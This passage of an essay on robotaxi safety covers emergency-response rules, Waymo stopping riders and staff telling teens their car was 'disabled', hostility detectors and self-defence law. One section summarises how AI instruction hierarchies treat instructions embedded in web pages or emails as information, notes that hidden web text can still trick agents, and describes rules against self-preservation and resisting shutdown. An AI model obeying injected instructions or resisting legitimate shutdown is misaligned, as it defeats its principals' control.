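| Give officials what they need to start sending such messages | 30 business days |

Only an emergency response official can send a geofencing message, which specifies a place and how long cars must stay away from it. The company has two minutes to instruct its cars, but a car already surrounded by a crowd could receive the instruction in time and still be unable to follow it.

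The remote employee must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Because the statute joins these with "or", a company might comply by providing only one. Makers of purpose-built vehicles, which often lack a steering wheel, worried about a draft rule requiring them to let officials move the car. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department returned to the statute's wording in response. If a car has manual controls that someone inside can use, police and firefighters must have access to them.

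The department's own regulations, announced on April 28, 2026, add penalties. The department may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter a closed zone, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions applied at once. Those on emergency response took effect on July 1, the same day as the statute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

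Police can now also send the company a notice of noncompliance when a car commits a moving violation. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno pulled over an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn but issued no citation because there was no driver (ABC7 News, *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn*, 2025). The car stopped for the police, so its software can recognize at least some official orders.

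San Francisco's transportation agency, working with the city's police and fire departments, sent the DMV a long list of complaints in December 2025 that the rules were too weak. The agency wanted a light or sign on the outside of each car to show whether it would stay stopped (SFMTA, 2025). An earlier draft had required one, but the DMV dropped that requirement after the industry objected, and the final rule requires only an indicator inside the cabin showing that the automated system is engaged. In one incident, firefighters reached an overturned car with injured people inside and found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up close by. They couldn't tell whether the driverless cars would move, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and their patients.

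The agency also objected to letting companies certify their own compliance with the 30-second limits, and asked for monthly figures. It had waited as long as 90 minutes for company crews to reach a stranded car, and wanted a limit on their response time. The department's April announcement does not mention such a limit.

### When cars fail to give way

San Francisco's motorcycle officers, who clear the route for visiting dignitaries, use whistles, gestures and spoken orders to hold back traffic. Driverless cars often misunderstand these signals, and the police have found that they need to park a motorcycle directly in front of each car. This takes officers away from other work and is dangerous on a motorcade route. In effect, an officer whose order fails has to rely on the car to avoid hitting them, which a robber standing in the road could also do.

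A police lieutenant in Austin told the Police Executive Research Forum that Cruise's cars had struggled to interpret lights and sirens in 2023 and 2024, and had driven too close to emergency vehicles.

Cars have also failed by staying put when officials needed them to leave. SFMTA describes an incident in which several cars drove too close to an emergency scene and then could not move because people or equipment were too near. This looks like the same caution that held Doug Fulop's car in place while a man attacked it. The problem should be easier to solve at a fire, because firefighters who want a car to leave will make room for it.

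NHTSA (2026), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, wrote to developers on July 8 about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare. But the agency had not opened a formal investigation into the problem, and Axios could not establish how the agency would punish a company (*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, 2026).

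The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch count of at least six emergencies, up to March 2026, in which responders had to take control of a Waymo. In early 2026, a Waymo on its way to collect a rider blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. An officer spoke to the company through the car, and after at least a minute the car drove into a parking garage. The voice link worked, but it took up the time of an officer at a shooting. In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, a spokesperson for the ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

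July's new rules and the federal letter did not prevent a Waymo from trying to drive past a police traffic break in San Francisco in November (Woodard, 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*). A phone line answered within 30 seconds doesn't help much once the car is already moving past the officer.

### What a passenger may ask for

A passenger is a principal with limited authority, entitled to direct the trip but not to order the car to speed or drive at somebody. When Fulop asked Waymo to move his car, he was giving an order about his trip, but he also had a claim to safety, which Waymo had a duty to take seriously because it was carrying him. The attacker had the same kind of claim, so Waymo could not settle the matter by pointing out that passengers don't control the car.

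California's rules give passengers a weaker guarantee of communication than they give officials. A firefighter at the window must be able to reach a person within 30 seconds. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires two-way communication with passengers when a failure or other condition would endanger them, but that provision sets no time limit.

The statute may still give trapped passengers a new way to get help, because it includes emergency dispatchers among the officials who can use the company's priority line. A dispatcher who takes a 911 call from someone in Fulop's position could call Waymo, reach a person within 30 seconds and ask for the car to leave. Fulop and Watson were both attacked before this became law on July 1, and there is no known case of a dispatcher trying it. The statute doesn't require the company to drive close to an attacker because a dispatcher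 asks. A dispatcher can't see the street either. But a company might find a public official's request harder to refuse than a frightened rider's.

### When the company stops its own riders

Operators and passengers sometimes want opposite things. On July 6, 2026, Waymo told police in San Mateo that two of its riders appeared drunk and were firing what looked like a gun out of the window. The company sent the car into a parking lot, where about half a dozen officers ordered the riders out. They were 15-year-old boys with an open container of alcohol and a toy gun that shoots soft water beads. Police released them to their parents, and NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* reports that charges were still possible.

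The second case involved a real weapon. Just before 4 a.m. on September 4, Waymo pulled over one of its cars in San Francisco and called the police because of what a spokesperson described as a "violation of our terms of service involving a firearm". Officers found a homemade rifle and arrested a boy and a girl, according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026). *Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle* (2026) reports that the rifle was loaded.

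Both stops are easy to defend given what Waymo knew at the time. Someone firing from a moving car endangers people on the street, and their safety outweighs a rider's choice of destination. The terms of service are a weaker reason. A company may end a ride when a customer breaks its rules, but that would also apply to a passenger who lit a cigarette, and few people would want armed police to respond to smoking.

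Waymo's handling of the first stop is more troubling. According to police quoted in KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), a Waymo employee told the boys that the car was having issues and was disabled. This may have kept them calm and been the safest thing to say to people who seemed to have a gun. Police also told AP (2026) that the boys were not locked in and could have left. But passengers who think their car has broken down can't make a sensible decision about leaving it, and Waymo usually advises passengers to stay inside after an unexpected stop. Waymo did not answer AP's question about whether it had told the boys it was pulling the car over.

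If companies lie about why a car stopped, their honest explanations become less useful too. A woman whose robotaxi stops at night needs to know whether it has a fault, a stranger is blocking it, or the operator has stopped it. She will be slower to follow a support agent's advice if she has read that agents sometimes invent breakdowns.

The cameras that made both stops possible are also controversial. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told NPR that watching riders is like a taxi driver glancing in the mirror. Alessandro Acquisti of MIT doubted that passengers understand how much the company records or how it will use the recordings. A live view of the cabin could bring help sooner to a passenger under attack, so the strictest privacy rule would reduce safety.

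The San Mateo case also shows that Waymo can send an occupied car somewhere its riders did not choose. Its staff had the authority to do that for Fulop and Watson but refused because people were standing next to their cars.

### Forged authority

Criminals could stop a machine that yields to authority by using a fake uniform, sign or command. None of the known attackers of robotaxi passengers did so, but the San Francisco activists used false authority in a similar way when they stopped cars with cones.

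A message sent through a channel that the company and the police have arranged in advance is harder to forge than a uniform or a hand signal, which anyone can copy. California requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but the requirement appears in a clause on cyberattacks. Those standards probably do little against a man in a reflective vest who waves a car into an alley, because he sends no electronic command.

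The new voice link raises a similar problem, since the person speaking at the car may not be an official. The employee who answers has to decide quickly, but can look through the cameras and ask the emergency dispatch center whether it has anyone at that address. Geofencing is easier to protect from impostors. Officials must notify a company before they start sending messages, and both sides can use the 30 business days that follow to agree on how to recognize a genuine one. Each message must also state how long it lasts, so a false one that got through would at least expire.

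How much proof a car should require depends on what the order would make it do. A stop usually wastes only a little time, so the car can obey first and let staff verify the order while it waits. San Francisco's motorcycle officers could not do their job if every car checked their identity before braking. If staff can't verify a stop order soon and the car has a clear way out, the order should lapse. The car should require proof before it obeys an order to unlock the doors, hand over the controls or drive toward people, because a false order could remove the passenger's main protection or injure someone outside.

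Under such a rule, an officer with a broken radio might lose control of a car that he had good reason to hold. The rule would still be better than the present situation, where a stranger can hold a car indefinitely and uniformed officers sometimes can't.

### How software agents rank instructions

AI companies have had to write down whose instructions their models should follow, because a model that reads email and browses the web constantly encounters instructions from strangers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions put OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then instructions from developers who build products with the model, then instructions from users. Instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output have no authority by default, and the model should treat them as information.

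Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users. Its approach to other people's instructions is much like OpenAI's. If a user shares an email that contains an order, Claude should not carry out the order but should take into account that the email contains one. A car could likewise treat the passer-by's shout about a child as something to check.

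The constitution generally gives operators more trust than users. An operator can narrow what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude should point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, even if the operator has restricted it to other topics. Robotaxi passengers could benefit from a similar guarantee. The operator could still stop a car if passengers were shooting from it, but would have to justify any lie it told them.

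Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of messages that falsely claim to come from someone with authority, especially when they ask for fewer restrictions rather than more caution. A fake operator message asking Claude to avoid swearing does no harm, since Claude would do that for any user who asked. The same reasoning supports having a car stop on weak evidence of authority but open its doors only on strong evidence.

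Both companies want their models to accept being switched off. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should not pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may object openly to a stop but should not undermine its legitimate principals' ability to impose one. If someone has stolen the model, Claude should withdraw its help but still not resist shutdown. Anthropic accepts that a thief could therefore turn Claude off, because a Claude that resisted thieves might also resist legitimate stops.

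That compromise suits software better than a taxi, because a chatbot rarely leaves anyone in danger when it stops. A software agent can also ignore a stranger's message saying "stop" without hitting anyone, whereas a car that ignores a stranger in its path could hit them. These documents describe how the models should behave, but in practice hidden text in a web page can still trick an agent into obeying it.

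### Coning as protest

The activists who stopped robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on them could accept all this and still defend what they did, without claiming any authority over the cars. They argue that companies and state officials put the cars on the city's streets without the city's consent, and that stopping a few empty ones is an easy and harmless way to object.

The complaint about consent has some merit. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise sell rides across San Francisco at all hours, although city officials had objected. The city still has little control. SFMTA complained in 2025 that it had only two weeks to comment on complex new rules, and that the DMV collects the fees while local agencies bear the costs. It also objected to police and firefighters acting as "valets" for disabled cars.

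In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and political breach of law that aims to change a law or policy. He expected participants to accept the legal consequences. Coning on the eve of the 2023 vote fits most of this description. It hurt nobody, anyone could undo it in seconds, and it had a clear political target. But the activists stayed anonymous, which makes it harder to say that they accepted the consequences. The egg-thrower in Denver has given no public reason, so his campaign doesn't qualify.

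The activists themselves required that the car be empty, and their case depends on that condition. Putting a cone on an occupied car strands a stranger, perhaps at night and in a place she would not have chosen. Strikes also inconvenience passengers, but a striking driver is withdrawing his own labor. It is also hard to see through dark windows whether a car is empty. Waymo's cars have riders aboard for about half of their California mileage, so careless protesters would often strand someone. A roof light showing that a car was empty would help careful protesters, but it would also show robbers which cars had passengers.

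Even an empty car can block an ambulance, and a company crew may take an hour or more to reach it. Critics can add that the riders are residents too, and that a few cyclists can't speak for a city. State regulators also held a public process, though San Francisco disliked the result. These objections are strongest against long or frequent blockades, and weaker against a protester who puts a cone on an empty car on a street with room to pass, stays beside it and removes the cone if they hear a siren.

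A protest can be justified without obliging the company to cooperate. Waymo would not wrong the activists by programming its cars to drive off once staff had confirmed that the cone marked no danger and nobody was close. Neither a campaigner nor a vandal has a right to direct the car, so its response does not have to depend on which of them left the cone.

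## Telling an emergency from a hostile act

A car can respond to a traffic cone the same way no matter who left it, but its response to a person in its way should depend on that person's motive. If someone leans on the hood, the car should get away if he is a robber but stay if he feels faint. Because the car can't observe motives, it has to estimate the chance of hostility from what people do, and then stay, leave or call for help even though the estimate may be wrong.

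### Signs of hostility

The car's cameras and microphones, together with the passenger, can provide several kinds of evidence. Each kind can have an innocent explanation, and an attacker who knows what the car looks for can avoid or fake most of them.

| Sign | Innocent cause | How an attacker could avoid or fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the car for a long time | Confusion, drink or illness | Step aside briefly, or take turns with an accomplice |
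| Coming back after the car has passed | Running after a friend who left a phone behind | Let a second person do the blocking farther on |
| Hitting the glass | Warning of a child under the car, or waking a sleeping rider | Stand quietly until the passenger gets out |
| Trying the doors | Mistaking the car for one's own ride, or shutting a door properly | Pose as the next rider |
| Shouting threats | A quarrel with somebody else, or mental illness | Say nothing, or shout for help |
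| A passenger's report of an attack | A frightened passenger's mistake | Scare the passenger into silence, or have an accomplice inside report a false attack |

Even a person touching a robotaxi's door may be working for the operator. Riders sometimes forget to close the doors, and companies pay nearby gig workers to do it, according to *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026).

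Returning to the car is probably stronger evidence of hostility than standing still in front of it. Most pedestrians are just crossing the road and have no reason to come back. One of the men who harassed Amina walked off and came back with a friend, and Doug Fulop's attacker had already crossed in front of the car when he turned around.

The most reliable signs of a hostile act are actions the attacker must take to succeed. A thief who wants to get through locked doors, for example, must try a handle or break a window. But he can leave that until the last few seconds, when the car has little time to react. Someone who only wants to frighten or delay the passenger doesn't need to touch the car at all.

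Passengers can notice words and tone that software may miss, and it would be hard to doubt three adults who reported, as Fulop's party did, that a man was punching their windows. But a passenger may have started the trouble. If a man is holding the bumper because the passenger has just stolen his phone, a car that drove away on the passenger's word alone would help a thief escape. Staff should therefore take passengers' reports seriously but also check the cameras.

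### A person lying in front of the car

Someone lying in front of a robotaxi may have collapsed, tripped or passed out drunk. The person may also be a protester, or an accomplice holding the car in place for a robber. No known attack on a robotaxi passenger has begun with someone lying in the road, but the trick would be easy because the car must not drive over anyone.

A wrong guess is also most dangerous when the person is on the ground, because he is low and close to the car, where some sensors may not detect him, and he can't jump aside. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) classes this as a failure of both perception and control.

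The car's response doesn't have to depend on whether the person is pretending. Remote staff can call 911 and ask for an ambulance and the police. If the cameras show that nobody is under the car and the road behind is clear, the car can back up a short distance and stop again with its hazard lights on. This still shields the person from traffic and puts the passenger a little farther from a possible ambush. If the cameras can't show this, the car should stay where it is.

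### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose people stop a fleet's cars 10,000 times by coming close to them, and 20 of these stops are hostile. A detector catches 95% of the hostile stops and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones.

| | Hostile stops | Innocent stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 200 | 219 |
| No alarm | 1 | 9,780 | 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 219 alarms are real, or about 9%. Even with a good detector, most alarms are false because there are so many innocent stops that 2% of them far outnumber the hostile ones. If 200 of the 10,000 stops were hostile, the same detector would raise 190 real alarms and 196 false ones. If hostile stops are more common on deserted streets late at night, an alarm there may therefore deserve more weight than an identical one outside a school.

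Several signs together are stronger evidence of hostility than one, provided that they have separate causes. If three independent signs are each ten times as common in hostile stops as in innocent ones, together they multiply the odds of hostility by 1,000, which raises its probability from 0.2% to about 67%. But a man in a psychotic episode may shout, bang on the glass and pull at the door, all because of the episode. The three signs together might then be little more evidence than one alone, which raises the probability only to about 2%. A car that treated them as independent would greatly overestimate the probability that the people who most need patience are hostile.

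The 200 false alarms would be intolerable if each one let the car drive at somebody, but they would be a small burden if each one only made an employee look at the camera feed. At the rate in the example, a detector running on every remote assistance stop that Hubbard counted in California would raise fewer than 40 alarms a day across the state.

### What published detectors can do

The closest published match to the detector in the example monitors children inside school buses. *Enhanced smart commuting with artificial intelligence*, from March 2026, describes a system that checks cabin video for hitting, shoving and fighting and raises an alert in under three seconds. It classified 91.3% of the test clips correctly. It caught 90.4% of the violent ones, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

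That last figure would be much lower on the street. The three results together imply that about 43% of the clips showed violence and that the system wrongly flagged about 8% of the peaceful ones. If it did equally well on people outside a robotaxi, which nobody has shown, it would raise about 820 alarms in the 10,000 stops above. Only 18 of them would be correct, so the share of correct alarms would fall from nearly 90% to about 2%.

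Lower false alarm rates are possible for easier tasks, such as detecting traffic jams, where no one is trying to evade detection. *Evaluation of Machine Vision-Based Automated Detection of Freeway Incidents* cites a neural network that caught 95.6% of freeway incidents during training, with 1.01% false alarms and an average detection time of 53 seconds.

*Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Cazáres Leyva, Gachuz Davila and colleagues, 2026) covers snatch-and-run thefts, which it describes as brief, subtle and "often indistinguishable from benign human interactions". The system tracks people's joints and measures how fast a hand moves, how far an arm reaches and how close two people are. It runs in real time on a small computer that would fit in a car. But the passenger's body may be hard to see through a car window, and the system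 would then miss half of the interaction.

Knowing what someone did earlier can help a machine interpret what they are doing now. In an example from *MA-CBP* (2025), a crime-prediction system used its record of a person repeatedly reaching toward car doors on a driveway to interpret the moment when that person opened a car and drove off. Another model's description of the same kind of footage included both a car theft and "no unusual or suspicious behavior" in the same sentence. A robotaxi has usually just arrived, so it has no such record of the people around it. Cars in a fleet could share sightings, but the company would then be tracking people on the street who had never agreed to it.

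Software also has trouble telling apart some actions that people distinguish easily. In *SOVABench*, Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2026) tested models on short surveillance clips of opposite actions, such as opening and closing a car door or loading and unloading a trunk. The task was hard for the models, even though each clip showed a single action and was cropped to the people and vehicle involved. A robotaxi would have to distinguish a stranger opening its door from a gig worker shutting it, amid everything else on the street. The models included small open ones from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

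Covered cameras are easier to detect. In *REVIVE*, Choudhry and Das (2026) added artificial obstructions to driving images, hiding 10% to 30% of each picture to imitate paint, stickers, mud and covers. Their software distinguished obstructed images from clean ones 97% of the time. On average, an object detector found only 59% as many of the objects in an obstructed image as in the clean version. But the software can't identify a motive. One of the simulated obstructions, a band across the bottom of the lens, represents mud or dirt, which may come from a vandal or a puddle.

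Choudhry and Das also tried to restore the hidden part of the picture. Copying it from an earlier clean frame worked best, raising the share of objects found to 97%, but a shift of two pixels between the frames cut that to 80%. They suggest that the method could suit a car that is stopped or moving slowly, as a blocked robotaxi is. Using it with people around the car would be risky, because an earlier frame can show empty road where somebody is now standing. An image-generating model did worse than no repair and could invent objects. A car should not rely on either method to decide that its way out is clear.

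None of these studies tested its system on strangers attacking an occupied robotaxi. The companies hold most of the footage needed for such a test and may have better detectors that they haven't published. Sherman Watson asked Waymo for the video of the attack on his car, and the company refused. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

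### The way out matters more than the label

As in the off-switch example, how sure a car must be that someone is hostile before it leaves depends mostly on how dangerous leaving would be. Let *p* be the chance that the person is hostile, *D* the harm to the passenger from staying if so, *k* the chance that moving will seriously injure someone, and *C* the cost of that injury. Moving is justified when

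*p* × *D* > *k* × *C*

Suppose *D* is 1 and *C* is 1,000, so that a serious injury is a thousand times as bad as what a passenger suffers in a typical hostile stop. Most of the known victims were frightened but unhurt, so a large ratio seems reasonable. If the car must push past somebody, *k* might be 0.01. The expected harm is then 10 from moving and at most 1 from staying, so the car should not move even if the person is certainly hostile. With a clear escape path, *k* might be 0.0001. The expected harm from moving is then 0.1, so the car should leave once *p* is above 0.1.

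The alarm in the earlier example raises *p* to 0.087, just below the threshold. A second sign that is five times as common in hostile stops, such as a passenger's call for help, would raise it to 0.32 if the two signs were independent. The car could also check its path more carefully. If that halved *k*, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and the alarm alone would be enough.

Checking whether the path is clear is probably more useful than judging a stranger's intentions. Driverless cars already measure free space and predict who may step into it constantly, whereas judging intentions is a new task with little data behind it. An attacker can also hide his intentions, but acting innocent won't make a blocked path look clear. He can still keep the car from leaving by standing in its path.

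Most of the people a car left behind under this rule would be innocent (about 11 in 12 at *p* = 0.087). Usually they would lose nothing, as when a car backs away from a lost tourist. But leaving could harm someone who needed the car to stay, such as a man who has collapsed and is now exposed to traffic. If leaving an innocent person does an average harm of 0.1, the threshold with a clear path rises from 10% to about 18%. Stopping again nearby and calling for help would lower the threshold again.

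The rule is harder to accept when the passenger is in serious danger. If attackers are about to get through the glass, *D* might be 50 instead of 1, and the formula would allow the car to push past somebody once *p* exceeded 0.2. If the car acted at that threshold, four out of five of the people it pushed past would be innocent. This might still give the better result on average, but that doesn't mean a company may put innocent people at risk to rescue its customer.

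### If an attacker's injury counts for less

The formula also gives an injury the same cost whoever suffers it. Many people would give less weight to an injury to a violent attacker than to one to a bystander, and how much less is a question for ethics and the law of self-defense. But the discount makes surprisingly little difference to what the car should do. Let *C*<sub>a</sub> be the cost of injuring an attacker and *C*<sub>i</sub> the cost of injuring an innocent person. The car should now move when

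*p* × *D* > *k* × (*p* × *C*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>i</sub>)

With *D* back at 1 and *C*<sub>i</sub> at 1,000, this gives the following thresholds.

| Cost of injuring an attacker | Push past someone (*k* = 0.01) | Leave by a clear path (*k* = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, the same as for anyone else | Never | *p* above 10% |
| 100 | Never | *p* above 9.2% |
| 0 | *p* above 91% | *p* above 9.1% |

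Even if an attacker's injuries counted for nothing, the car would have to be 91% sure that the person blocking it was an attacker before pushing past, because it might be wrong. The detector's 9% is far below that. When the car has a clear path, discounting an attacker's injuries makes little difference, because almost nobody gets hurt.

Innocent people may also be easier to hit. An attacker is usually alert and can jump back when the car moves, but a confused old man, a drunk or someone having a seizure may not. The behavior of such people is also likely to trigger false alarms. If innocent people were twice as likely as attackers to be injured, the 91% in the table would rise to 95%.

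### When the checkers are busy

A person watching the cameras could correct many of the detector's mistakes. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that an alarm has put *p* at 0.087 and the car has a clear path. Leaving at once would bring an average loss of 0.013. Suppose also that a hostile stop does its harm evenly over ten minutes and that an employee can correctly tell in one minute whether the stop is an attack. Waiting for the answer and leaving only if the danger is real would then bring an average gain of 0.07. If the answer takes nine minutes, the gain is zero.

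On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo said the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But at about 5 p.m., requests began arriving faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

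In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymos drove in the area that day, so they averaged nearly two stops each. Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026) mistakenly reports the stops as 1,593 stalled vehicles. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and crews or first responders had to move the rest.

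The city had trouble reaching Waymo. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine's route to a working fire, and a dispatcher was still on hold about it 21 minutes after the city first told the companies to avoid the area.

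This had also happened on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. California's new rule requires calls to this line to be answered within 30 seconds, but a car will stay stuck if the assistants who can release it are busy.

The outage involved no attackers, but it shows how human checking fails. Each assistant can cover dozens of cars because the cars normally need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once. If each answer took a minute, 70 assistants, the number on duty in February 2026, would need almost 12 minutes to answer one question from each of 829 cars, even if they did nothing else. That is longer than the attack on Watson, which lasted about ten minutes.

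Large crowds can have a similar effect. According to Barmann, San Francisco's mayor complained that Waymos got stuck in traffic lanes during the fireworks on July 4, 2026. On such a night, people around the cars shout, bang on things and stand in the road for fun. The detector would raise most of its false alarms when staff had the least time to sort through them. An attacker could exploit this without any planning, or could plan ahead and add to staff's workload with fake ride requests or a few well-placed cones.

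Waymo has since added alerts for a sudden rise in requests from cars about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars send fewer such requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, it described a system for handling urgent problems first, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The company declined to tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had given Senator Markey figures for both in February.

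Even a detector whose alarms are mostly false would help decide which stops to check first. In the example, it would flag 219 of the 10,000 stops, including 19 of the 20 attacks.

### Sleeping riders and false alarms

Staff can also have a clear view and still not know what is happening. The employees who called the police to San Mateo in July saw what looked like a gun but was a toy. More often, staff can't tell why a rider hasn't got out at the end of a trip. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride in Los Angeles and woke nearly an hour after it had ended, when firefighters opened the door. Carlson and Lung report that a Waymo employee had repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers before calling 911.

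A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger by the shoulder. A robotaxi's remote staff have only a camera and a loudspeaker, and often can't tell whether a rider is asleep or having a medical emergency. Dispatchers in Austin treat a call as a possible heart attack if they can't tell whether the rider is breathing. Only about 3% of the city's calls about sleeping riders end with a trip to the hospital, according to Transport Topics. It also cites Austin officials, who said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

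So emergency services already respond to a kind of alarm that is correct less often than the hostility alarm in the example. They are right to, because ignoring a heart attack may kill someone, while sending a crew to a sleeping man wastes some time. The same reasoning supports calling the police when staff can't tell whether a passenger is under attack.

But these calls take crews away from other work. Roger Patterson, a commander in Austin's ambulance service, told the city council in April that he did not want to commit so many resources to them when most riders turn out to be fine. Police could reach the same view of hostility alarms if cars sent them straight to 911. It would be better for the company's staff to look first and pass on what they see. If they took longer than a set time, the call would go through anyway. A passenger who says someone is breaking the window should not have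 to wait for that check.

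## Force, self-defence and the law

A human driver at the wheel of Sherman Watson's robotaxi might lawfully have driven at the men smashing its windows. Self-defence law protects people who use force because they reasonably believe that they, or someone with them, are about to be badly hurt. A car has no such beliefs, and its engineers decide how it will behave long before any attack. It is therefore unclear whether the same protection covers a robotaxi that drives at its attackers.

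### What a driver may do

Driving into someone can easily kill him, so the rules on deadly force usually apply. California judges explain them to juries using the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 505. Justifiable Homicide* (2025). A killing is justified only if the defendant reasonably believed that he or someone else, such as a passenger, was in imminent danger of death or great bodily injury, and that he had to use deadly force immediately to prevent it. He must also have used no more force than was reasonably necessary, a limit lawyers call proportionality.

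A danger is imminent only if it seems to require action at once. Harm expected later is not imminent, however likely. The danger doesn't have to be real, so a driver who reasonably mistook a toy gun for a real one could still claim self-defense.

Lesser force needs less justification. Under the council's *CALCRIM No. 3470. Right to Self-Defense or Defense of Another (Non-Homicide)* (2025), a danger of any bodily injury, or even of being touched unlawfully, can justify a proportionate response. This would cover a driver pushing a man's arm back out of a window. It might also cover rolling the car slowly against his legs, but if he fell under a wheel, a jury would have to decide whether the driver had used only slight force.

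States differ on when a robbery justifies deadly force and whether a defender must retreat. In California, a robbery justifies deadly force only if the victim reasonably fears great bodily injury or death. The New York State Senate's *Justification; use of physical force in defense of a person* contains no such condition for robbery, but it forbids deadly force against a deadly attack if the defender knows that retreating would keep everyone completely safe. California imposes no duty to retreat, so a driver there could be within his rights even if he could have reversed away, provided a jury found the force reasonable.

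Many escapes involve no force. A driver who flees through a red light without touching anybody needs a defense only to the traffic violation, and necessity may provide one. The council's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) requires an emergency that threatens significant harm, no adequate legal alternative, and an act that creates no greater danger than it avoids. The defendant must also not have substantially contributed to the emergency, and must prove all this to be more likely than not. When a defendant claims self-defense, however, the prosecution must disprove the claim beyond a reasonable doubt. On paper, a driver who hits an attacker therefore has a lighter burden of proof than one who runs a red light to avoid him, although few prosecutors would pursue the red-light violation.

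### Alexian Lien's escape

On September 29, 2013, Alexian Lien was driving his wife and two-year-old daughter up the Henry Hudson Parkway in New York when a motorcyclist pulled in front of his Range Rover and slowed sharply. Lien hit the motorcycle from behind and stopped, and other riders surrounded the car. According to DNAinfo (2013), they slashed his tires and banged on the windows. Lien accelerated away, running over several motorcycles and a rider named Edwin Mieses.

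DNAinfo's *Biker Crushed by SUV on Highway Wanted to Calm Confrontation, Family Says* (2013) lists a fractured spine, several broken ribs, a punctured lung and a torn aortic valve among Mieses's injuries, which left him paralyzed. His family's lawyer said Mieses had been trying to calm the confrontation when Lien ran him over. Even if that is true, a California court could excuse a driver in Lien's position, because self-defense there can cover an accidental injury to a bystander.

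The police said that Lien quite likely feared for his safety and that they did not expect to charge him, according to press reports reproduced by the blog Angry Asian Man (2013). Prosecutors never charged him, so no court ruled on whether his driving was lawful. The case shows only that prosecutors may decline to charge a frightened parent who drives through a crowd.

Driving off also failed to end the attack. The riders chased the family to St. Nicholas Avenue and West 178th Street in Manhattan, dragged Lien out and beat him. A robotaxi that obeyed the speed limit and stopped for the next pedestrian would be easier to catch.

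### The case for giving a robotaxi the same freedom

Discussing the attack on Doug Fulop's car, The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* raises the question of whether human standards of self-defense can reasonably apply to a machine. The argument that they can might run as follows:

1. A human driver may use force against an attacker when a passenger is in imminent danger of serious injury and nothing less will work.
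2. Whatever someone may lawfully do in person to defend another, he may also do through a machine.
3. The car or its remote staff can know enough about the threat to meet the conditions that a driver would have to meet.
4. In some attacks, locked doors and a call to the police are not enough.
5. Passengers could not turn the rule against innocent people.
6. So, in those attacks, a robotaxi may drive at an attacker if a human driver could have done so.

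The law supports the first premise. The other premises can all be challenged, and the California Supreme Court has rejected a claim close to the one about machines.

### A gun wired to a garage door

In 1970, after a theft from his home in San Anselmo, California, Don Ceballos noticed pry marks on his garage door. He wired a loaded .22 caliber pistol to the door so that it would fire if anyone opened the door a few inches. Two days later, while he was out, two teenagers broke the lock. The pistol shot one of them, an unarmed 16-year-old, in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

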